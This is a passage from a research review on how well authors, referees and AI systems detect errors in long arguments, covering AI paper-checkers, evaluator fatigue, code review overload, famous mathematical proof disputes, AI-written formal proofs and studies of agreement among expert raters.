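For most of the AI reviewers, less than 10% of the objections to the unaltered papers were clearly wrong. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. For the leading systems, 30% of these were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so someone still has to check them. AI models decided which errors each review had found, and the researchers compared those decisions with a person's for only one paper.

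AI systems have found errors in published papers too. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from the older model GPT-5 that found 60% of 90 planted errors. The researchers then examined 316 errors it had reported in 60 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal, and confirmed 263 of them. They considered 86 of the confirmed errors potentially serious. In one paper, a proof wrongly assumed that two networks with the same overall summary must also have the same end points.

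Authors and referees had let all of these errors through, although some referees may have noticed minor ones and not mentioned them. The researchers chose only papers in which the checker had reported something serious, so the 60 papers are not typical.

Errors that undermine a paper's main claims seem to be harder to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 such errors, one at a time, and filtered out trivial ones. GPT-5 did best of five models, but the faulty passage was among its first three guesses only 19% of the time and among its first ten 39% of the time. The same model had found 60% of the errors in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, where some errors were simple miscalculations or typos.

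Two 2026 studies with weaker models also found low detection rates. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a small model to keep a log of a paper's claims and return to those it had not yet verified. The model found 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative they tested. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors, leaving evidence against each one in the paper. Two open-weight models found 12% of them in ordinary reviews and 22% when told to cross-check the paper's statements. In the ordinary reviews, neither model detected any reversed trends.

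These low rates are due more to the particular models tested than to the difficulty of the errors, since the best systems did well in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues. But that study deliberately left out interpretation and other matters without a clear right answer, and its papers were at most 20 pages long. None of these experiments tested whether a reader, human or AI, can find a hidden assumption in a long conceptual argument.

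### Comparing authors with outside readers

Evaluators could still have an advantage despite their low detection rates, since authors might find even fewer of the errors in their own papers. None of these experiments asked the authors to look for the same errors as the human and AI evaluators.

Researchers making such a comparison would need to use authors' own errors, because authors would often notice if someone had planted errors in their text. They could ask authors who had just finished a manuscript to check it once more, and pay specialists in the same field to check it for the same length of time. A panel could then examine every reported error without knowing who had reported it. AI checkers could report further errors that both the authors and the specialists had missed.

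The panel would also have to count mistaken objections. Otherwise outside readers might seem better only because they objected to more things.

Authors also know the manuscript better than outside readers do, which could help them find errors or make them skim over familiar passages, and they usually believe its conclusion. The researchers could ask everyone beforehand how likely the conclusion is to be true, and include some outside readers who had already studied the manuscript closely. Comparing authors with readers who know the manuscript equally well and share their view of its conclusion would come close to isolating the effect of authorship, which the switched syllogisms could not do.

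Such an experiment would be large but feasible. If authors found 20% of the errors and outside readers found 30%, the researchers would need about 290 errors for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming that each search for an error is independent. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built reported an average of 4.7 errors per published paper, so about 60 papers might be enough. The researchers would need more papers if readers tended to find or miss errors in the same paper together.

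This design works for proofs, calculations and trial reports, where a panel can usually establish what is an error. In conceptual alignment research, panel members might disagree about what is an error as much as the author and the reader do. Researchers could instead count the objections that authors accept after discussing them, but then anyone reading a stubborn author's paper would score poorly, even if their objections were valid.

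## Studies of tired, hurried and overloaded evaluators

Puzzle experiments last a few minutes, whereas a referee may need days for one paper and have several more waiting. Referees may therefore miss some errors because of evaluator fatigue, a decline in the quality of judgement as an evaluator works longer or handles more material. Attention may lapse during monotonous checking, or readers may decide that more effort isn't worth it. A break might restore attention, but a long argument may also have more premises than anyone can keep in mind, and then even a rested and eager reader will struggle.

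### Watching for rare signals

In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that later experiments found a decline within five minutes on some tasks. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still disputed. The task may exhaust people, or it may be so dull that their minds wander.

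A referee checking pages of algebra is also looking for rare signals, since most lines are correct. But the evidence for a vigilance decrement is much weaker in real work than in laboratories. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the decrement in a medical database, but only four examined people doing their actual jobs. One was the wartime radar report. Another found no decrement in 16 radar operators. In the third, airport screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20. In the fourth, Norwegian radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers over their first 100 cases and raised 19% fewer false alarms.

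Taylor-Phillips and her team then analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Two specialists examined each woman's images independently, at their own pace, and took breaks when they liked. As they worked through 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they detected did not change. They sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per case, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. For many of the women, the two specialists worked through the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end can't explain the drop in recalls.

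The specialists apparently became more reluctant to raise an alarm, which did little harm because most of the alarms they stopped raising were false. If referees change in the same way, they will make fewer mistaken objections late in a paper. Whether they also miss more flaws depends on how obvious the flaws are, and the Norwegian results suggest that a similar change can do harm.

Reading mammograms also differs from refereeing a long paper because each mammogram is a separate case, read in a median of 36 seconds, while page 80 of a paper depends on page 12. Researchers could test referees directly by planting the same error early in some copies of a paper and late in others.

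### Judges, nurses and the will to continue

The best-known evidence that experts tire comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The boards ruled for the prisoner in about 65% of the first cases in a session and almost none of the last. After a food break, the rate returned to 65%. The researchers cautiously suggested that repeated decisions exhaust judges, who then take the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

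Critics replied that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues found that the decline remained after they allowed for this. But Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that scheduling could produce a similar decline without fatigue. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end the session with unfavourable rulings and begin the next with a favourable one. When Glöckner simulated a judge who did not tire, the share of favourable rulings fell from well above average to almost none.

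The simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take. Without that assumption, the drop was only about 15%, and it appeared only because the simulation discarded the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did. So judges may still tire, but we can't use the fall from 65% to nearly zero to measure how much.

Ego depletion, the theory behind the tired judges, holds that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. Large replications found little evidence for it. A study in 23 laboratories found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, and *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, found 0.06. Neither effect was statistically significant.

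In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) objected that the tiring task in the first of these studies may have been too weak. He later led a study in which 2,078 people did 30 to 40 minutes of demanding work before the test. *Revisiting ego depletion* (2025) reports that the effect this time was 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations and hardly varied between the 14 laboratories. At that size, a randomly chosen tired person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 59% of the time.

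The psychologist Michael Inzlicht thinks this study rediscovered ordinary fatigue. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he points out that older fatigue research found effects mostly after hours of work, and that its main theories describe tired people as less willing to make an effort, not less able. If so, how well a tired referee reads will depend partly on how much she cares about the result.

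The most careful recent field study found no evidence that fatigue affected decisions. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, using an analysis plan they had fixed before seeing the data. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a shift (6.5 hours in, on average) took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started (0.6 hours in). The researchers expected tired nurses to rate cases as more urgent and to fall back on their usual rating more often. They found almost no difference on either measure, and comparing calls before and after breaks gave the same result. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

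They also showed how easily someone could have reached the opposite conclusion. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around eight in the morning and 21.1% around midnight. The difference probably reflects who calls at night, but it could be mistaken for an effect of fatigue. Many earlier studies of decision fatigue relied on this kind of comparison between times of day.

The result is reassuring about short, repeated decisions. The median call lasted 6.6 minutes, the nurses had software to guide them, and the researchers measured which ratings the nurses chose, not whether the ratings were right. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* summarises a study of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings, which found that analysts forecast less accurately when they had issued many forecasts that day. But days with many forecasts may also be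 days with a lot of confusing news.

Readers who have found no flaw in most of a long argument should read the rest more carefully than the beginning, even though losing interest may seem sensible by then. Suppose a 200-step argument has a 50% chance of containing one flaw, equally likely to be in any step. Each step then starts with a 1 in 400 chance of being faulty. If a reader correctly judges the first 150 steps to be sound, the chance that the argument has a flaw drops to 20%, but the chance for each remaining step rises to 1 in 250. The exception is when the sound steps have convinced the reader that the author is unusually careful.

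### Twice as much code to review

Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a shared program, so software companies have detailed records of what happens when reviewers get more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Ten months later they had done so, and the company had 3.1 times as many changes in total but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

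| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many changes as before, slightly more per reviewer, and that the median reviewer steadily commented on about three changes a month. The number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Reviewers don't seem to have become lazier, but each seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and the extra changes exceeded it.

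But the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which suggests they were not busy repairing it. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they warn that both measures miss many defects. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code.

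Software companies also commonly run automated tests on a change before accepting it, so we can't tell from a steady rate of reversals how much of the checking these tests did and how much the AI reviewers did. The tests may matter a lot, because they run the program and compare its output with the expected output, and they work equally well on the first change of the day and the hundredth. Customers find more faults once the program is in use.

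Software can partly test some arguments, for example by checking a proof or recalculating a paper's figures. Conceptual alignment research has no such tests, and no customers who will soon complain if an argument is wrong. If its reviewers became as overloaded as these programmers, a low retraction rate would be very weak evidence of quality.

The company may not be typical, since it had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. AI reviewers may not relieve the pressure much. In a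 survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used them had no less difficulty keeping up.

### More premises than a reader can hold

Most people can hold only a handful of unfamiliar items in working memory, the information they keep active while thinking, and this limits a reader from the first hour. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* summarises experiments in which accuracy on vigilance tasks fell faster when people also had to remember where things were on a screen. This suggests that memory load and fatigue make each other worse, but remembering positions on a screen is very different from remembering the premises of an argument.

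Specialists can partly get around the limit. A mathematician who knows a theorem well can treat its whole proof as one item. When a theory introduces its own concepts, only the author has had time to learn such shortcuts, so in this respect the author may evaluate it better than any outside reader.

Readers can also list every premise and the page where it appears, which lets them compare page 80 with page 12 without remembering either. Fang and colleagues trained a small AI model to keep such a list, and it did only slightly better than the alternatives. Making the list also takes time, so readers in a hurry will probably skip it. The typical reader of the heart trial spent about 20 minutes on it, which is too little time to get tired or to make a list.

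### Length as a sign of quality

An overloaded evaluator may judge a text by something easier to see than its quality, such as its length. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They padded ten reviews of submitted papers from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding information. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. 458 reviewers and senior reviewers from the conference each rated one review, in either its original or padded form.

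The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Of the individual criteria, padding most improved the score for whether the review covered everything it should, adding 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Raters also thought the writers of padded reviews had understood the paper slightly better. The raters were experts in the field who had the paper in front of them, and a 755-word review takes only a few minutes to read.

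Length may be a reasonable clue to a review's quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which journal articles that had received longer reviews were later cited more often. But the clue stops working when writing more takes no effort, as is now the case for anyone with a language model. The AI judge in the Google DeepMind experiment on debate also favored length. The NeurIPS trial concerned reviews rather than papers, and padding a 100-page argument might annoy readers more than it impressed them.

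### What breaks, pay and shared work could change

Breaks are an obvious remedy for lapses of attention, but after a break of 20 minutes or more, the specialists in the mammography study again recalled more women for unnecessary tests. The study suggests letting experts choose when to take breaks. Feedback may also help. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) found that regular feedback reduced the decline in vigilance, by an amount that depended on people's cognitive ability. Referees hardly ever get such feedback. Airport security adds simulated weapons to the X-ray images that screeners check, and an editor could similarly plant a few errors in a manuscript and later tell the referee which ones she missed.

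Pay could help if tired readers are unwilling rather than unable to continue. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) argues for rewarding reviewers partly on the basis of authors' ratings. But the raters in the NeurIPS study would have rewarded padding, and authors in that study rated reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it. A reviewer who wanted the money would therefore write long, friendly reviews. Paying for each confirmed error would avoid this, but only in fields where people can agree on what counts as an error.

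Dividing the work among readers helps when there is too much of it, as there was at the software company. This takes more effort for a long argument than for a pile of small changes, because anyone reading a later section first has to learn the concepts from the earlier ones. It also doesn't help readers find contradictions between distant sections. None of these remedies exposes a hidden assumption that the reader shares with the author.

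## The historical record of scientific disputes and long proofs

A scientific dispute can last for decades, compared with the days or weeks a referee has, so experts have time to answer each other's objections and gather new evidence. In *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, Mercier and Heintz (2013) used this longer record to extend the argumentative theory to experts. They argued that scientists are as biased as anyone else when defending their own ideas, but change their minds when others give them good arguments.

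### How scientists defend and judge ideas

Some of the evidence for bias comes from a 1977 experiment in which Mahoney and DeMonbreun gave scientists the 2–4–6 task. Participants are told that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 follow a rule, and they try to discover it by proposing other triples and hearing whether these fit. Many people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and test only triples that fit their guess, so they never find out that any three increasing numbers fit the rule. Fewer than 40% of the scientists found the rule.

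The psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied how scientists reason in their own laboratories. When a result contradicted their hypothesis, they blamed a technical problem in nearly 90% of cases. In laboratory meetings, colleagues rejected many of junior researchers' explanations and pushed them to find a new hypothesis. This is close to an evaluation advantage among working experts, because the researcher and the colleagues were judging the same explanation. But the colleagues may have been wrong, since experiments often fail for technical reasons and the person who ran one usually knows most about what could have gone wrong.

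Mercier and Heintz also argue against the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that new theories win only when their opponents die. Historical studies have found that younger scientists are barely more likely than older ones to accept a new theory. Geologists developed plate tectonics in the mid-1960s, and it was in textbooks by the early 1970s. By the end of that decade, close to 90% of the American geologists in one survey considered it established.

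Mercier and Heintz are less optimistic about a referee working alone. In another of Mahoney's experiments, psychologists reviewed a fake article and were much more critical when its result went against their favoured theory. They also rated its presentation of the data lower. Mercier and Heintz blame the lack of dialogue, which they think allows the biases people show when producing arguments to affect the review. If they are right, the advantage depends more on discussion than on the argument being someone else's.

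### When new data settle the dispute

The acceptance of plate tectonics depended heavily on new data. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea for half a century. Mercier and Heintz accept that this may have been rational given the evidence at the time. Opinion changed quickly after measurements of magnetism in the ocean floor matched what a spreading sea floor would produce. Geologists were evidently willing to change their minds, but we can't tell how well they would have judged the theory without those measurements.

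A dispute about the electron makes careful evaluation look even less reliable. Robert Millikan argued that electric charge comes in units of a fixed size, while Felix Ehrenhaft reported charges smaller than that unit. Millikan published only 58 of his 140 observations of oil drops, and his belief in a smallest charge guided the selection. Ehrenhaft had started with the same belief but gave it up because of his own measurements. Millikan was right, even though Ehrenhaft was more willing to follow his data. A reader in 1913 who judged the two men by how impartially they reasoned could easily have chosen the wrong side.

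The historical studies also mostly concern theories that turned out to be right. To measure how well scientists tell good theories from bad ones, historians would need to know how often scientists accept bad ones. Mercier and Heintz say that critics rarely accuse scientists of accepting poorly supported claims, but they give no count. Ego depletion is one counterexample, since many psychologists accepted it before large replications found little evidence for it.

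### The Kepler conjecture

Long arguments should be easiest to evaluate in mathematics. Proofs can be as long and specialised as any theory, but mathematicians share a standard of correctness and don't have to wait for an experiment.

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved this in 1998 with a long written argument and extensive computer calculation. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees checked many individual claims and found each essentially correct. They became strongly convinced that the approach worked but could not check everything, and the full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

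Hales had by then started a project to produce a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines this as a proof checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Users of the project's main program have to trust only a few hundred lines of its code. The hardest of the calculations took about 5,000 hours of processor time to verify.

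The theorem held up, so the referees' overall judgement was right. But Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors along the way, and they had already found a significant one in the hardest part of the written argument. Spot checks can easily miss this many errors. If a referee checks 300 claims at random and finds no mistake, up to about 1% of the claims could still be wrong, or 50 in a proof with 5,000 claims.

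Hales and colleagues also had to rewrite the proof before a computer could check it. The new version states every hypothesis and breaks long arguments into short lemmas. Because the computer checked this version and not the original, they do not claim that the original was free of errors.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, after working on it mostly in secret for seven years. Earlier that year, he had taken his Princeton colleague Nicholas Katz through a new method that the proof relied on, and Katz had found nothing wrong with it.

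The journal then divided the roughly 200-page manuscript among six referees. Katz was one of them, and his part included the same method. This time he worked through it line by line and emailed Wiles whenever he did not understand something. Wiles answered most of the questions quickly, but one exposed a step he had not justified. He and his former student Richard Taylor needed about a year to find a way around it. The final proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026).

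Katz was evaluating someone else's argument on both occasions, so authorship can't explain why he found the gap only on the second. He may have needed the written text, responsibility for only part of it, or more time. The dialogue helped too. Katz's question led Wiles to see that he had no answer, so Katz did not have to prove that the step was wrong.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising a more modern proof, reports in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that the model followed a 1995 account of the argument by Wiles and Taylor. The experts who accepted the repaired argument in the 1990s were therefore right.

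The model wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). That is about 100,000 lines for each page of the published proof. Some of the code is probably wordier than necessary, and much of it proves earlier results that Wiles could cite. But the ratio gives some idea of how much a human referee has to supply from memory or take on trust.

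### The abc conjecture

In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, with a claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. The product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is usually larger than *c*. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. The conjecture is that if you raise the product to any fixed power greater than 1, only finitely many exceptions remain.

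Mochizuki's papers introduced so many new concepts that few specialists worked through them. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with him and concluded that it fails at one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki treats certain copies of the same mathematical object as distinct. Scholze and Stix argued that once these copies are matched consistently, the inequality he needs no longer follows. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified away distinctions the proof depends on.

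A journal published by Mochizuki's own institute printed the papers in 2021. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. By late 2025, a small group of specialists accepted the proof, but most other number theorists who had expressed a view did not. Mochizuki was by then discussing whether to translate it into Lean.

This dispute had much of what helped with Wiles's proof, including expert readers, years of work, face-to-face discussion and an objection to one specific step. But Mochizuki and his critics disagree about how to interpret the objects in that step, so the objection did not settle the dispute. Outsiders also have trouble deciding whom to trust, because people who have spent years learning the theory may understand it better than its critics, or may have spent those years on it because they found it convincing.

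Referees sometimes accept a faulty argument even when the concepts are familiar. In 2025, a computer science journal published a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, roughly the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, object that the paper makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem it studies. The paper's authors replied to the criticism. In an update on the blog Computational Complexity (2025), Allender also pointed out that a known algorithm by Williams runs faster than the paper's theorem allows. Like the hollow cube in the dispute Lakatos described, the algorithm lets people test the conclusion without finding the faulty step.

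### Mathematicians judging AI-written proofs

AI systems have given mathematicians many more proofs to evaluate. In February 2026, *First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions from mathematical research whose answers had never been published, and the organisers posted the answers in encrypted form. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and initially thought that six of its proofs were likely to be correct. After commentary from the organisers and further analysis by other mathematicians, the company concluded that one of the six, the proof for the second problem, was wrong (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

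Outsiders corrected a verdict that people on the producer's side had reached, which fits the evaluation advantage. But the outsiders could compare the proof with the organisers' own solution, while reviewers of a new result have no existing solution to compare it with.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test with ten new problems. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions of at most 12 pages, and two or three specialists refereed each one without knowing which system had written it. The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. At least one system's solution passed for seven of the ten problems.

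The referees noticed that the AI systems often treated routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. One solution relied on a theorem nearly identical to the result it was supposed to prove, citing an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. Another assumed that a property holds everywhere, although the result it cited guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows for exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues say this error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

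A reader who checked steps at random would probably approve most of such a proof, because the routine steps are correct. The specialists knew which step was hard and could check it first. They also had advantages that referees of new theories lack, since the problems had known solutions of at most eight pages, and comments in the reports show that some referees had seen them.

### A refutation that spread within days

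In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical papers, and soon afterwards an AI refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n* once *n* is large enough.

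The refutation came with a Lean proof for a slightly slower version of the algorithm, still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had written simpler proofs that give somewhat slower algorithms. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false (Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Three experts agreed to study the proof with OpenAI. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

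Fortnow could accept the result before reading the proof because a computer had checked it. Experts have long had to accept some results without such a check. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he says he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise, but he gave up on fully understanding several famous ones and trusted their authors and other readers. If many experts do this, a proof that a whole field accepts may have had only a handful of independent readers. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), on the same blog, Fortnow noted that few qualified referees are willing to check long, specialised proofs carefully.

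Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says. Buzzard warns in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) that AI-written Lean code needs certain tests before people rely on it, and that in many cases nobody has yet done them systematically.

Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an AI proof in his own field is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it. As a graduate student, Fortnow checked every step of a difficult proof but could not explain the intuition behind it to his adviser.

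### Which of these methods philosophical arguments can use

Philosophers can divide a long argument among several readers, question its author and look for a simpler version. Simplifying may be especially useful, because a flaw is easier to find in a shorter argument and a second author may notice an assumption the first one made. But simplifying a philosophical argument can also change what it claims, and people may then disagree about whether the new version is still the same argument. Scholze and Stix ran into this problem even in mathematics.

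Authors can also borrow the structure of formal proofs without using a computer language. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite proofs as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check the modules one at a time. The model found more of the known errors in 100 mathematics papers this way than when it checked the original text.

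One error caught in a competition proof was a step that used a stronger version of an earlier result without acknowledging the change. The earlier result was that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but the step assumed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. Similar slips are easy to make in philosophy, where a word such as "goal" can have a weak meaning in one chapter and a stronger one in the next.

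Formal checking could expose missing premises in a philosophical argument, but people would still have to judge the stated premises and the definitions. Mathematicians have largely agreed on the axioms and on most definitions, so they have little to dispute there. In conceptual alignment research, most of the disagreement would probably remain after formal checking.

### Famous cases and ordinary ones

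The proofs by Hales and Wiles received far more attention than most papers get, so they show what expert evaluation can achieve when many capable people are determined to get the answer right. Famous disputes, in contrast, make expert evaluation look less reliable than it usually is. The dispute over the abc conjecture is famous partly because it is unusual, and thousands of correct proofs have passed review without anyone writing about them.

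The AI-written papers are also a selected group. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026), on Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's AI solved less than 10% of the problems it was given, so an expert who read only the released papers would be misled about how often it succeeds. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Of the roughly 400 that did not, three had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but specialists had had only five weeks to read them. Reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

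Mathematicians could now measure how reliable their ordinary refereeing is. They could choose 100 published proofs at random, have AI systems formalise them, and ask specialists to examine every step the systems couldn't formalise. If five proofs had serious gaps, the error rate among published proofs would probably lie between about 2% and 11%. They would also need to include rejected papers to find out how often referees turn down correct proofs. Philosophers could also sample arguments at random, but they have no comparable way to find out which are sound.

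## Studies of agreement between expert evaluators

When nobody can find out which arguments are sound, researchers usually measure whether evaluators agree. Agreement can show that the evaluators share a standard, since people who were guessing would not keep reaching the same verdicts, but it can't show that the standard is good. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) imagine two committees that both select papers by their number of references. The committees would agree with each other but choose the wrong papers.

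Disagreement between two evaluators limits how accurate they can be on average. If they give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 20% of arguments, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. If they never disagree, their average error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

More agreement can make a joint verdict less informative. Suppose two evaluators each judge 80% of arguments correctly. If they make mistakes independently, they agree on 68% of the arguments, and about 94% of their shared verdicts are correct. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every argument but only 80% of their shared verdicts are correct, so the second evaluator adds no information.

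### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

The most relevant study for conceptual alignment research is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), posted in July 2026. It is about questions, such as whether humans have free will, that have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method for settling them, but on which people can make progress by debating arguments.

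Their main thesis is that people can agree more when rating arguments about such questions than when rating the conclusions, especially when they see each argument in context. For example, philosophers disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. But people on both sides can see that the theory has problems if the amount of welfare is infinite, and that this objection hardly matters to someone who defends it only for finite cases. If the thesis is right, evaluators might agree about the arguments in alignment theory even while their estimates of AI risk differ widely.

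The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and other topics. Many of the positions come from books, blogs and student coursework, and AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, 946 of which are Emery Cooper's. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What it measures |
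|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one problem |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

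Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Without X, Z would have a 50% chance, a third lower, so an attack on X has a centrality of ⅓. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is ⅙. Cooper and colleagues compare only the product because raters often could not tell whether a critique was weak or beside the point.

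### Two objections to the same argument

Many philosophers hold that no conclusion about what ought to be the case follows from premises about what is the case. One position in the dataset offers a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look like statements of fact. One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another objects to premise 2, because it implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. Three people rated both critiques:

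| | Objection to premise 1 | Objection to premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The objection to premise 1 fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes. A person who thinks nothing is right or wrong could accept premise 1, but could not also accept premise 2, which makes Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs true. The AI model Claude Opus 4 missed this and gave the objection an overall score of 0.9.

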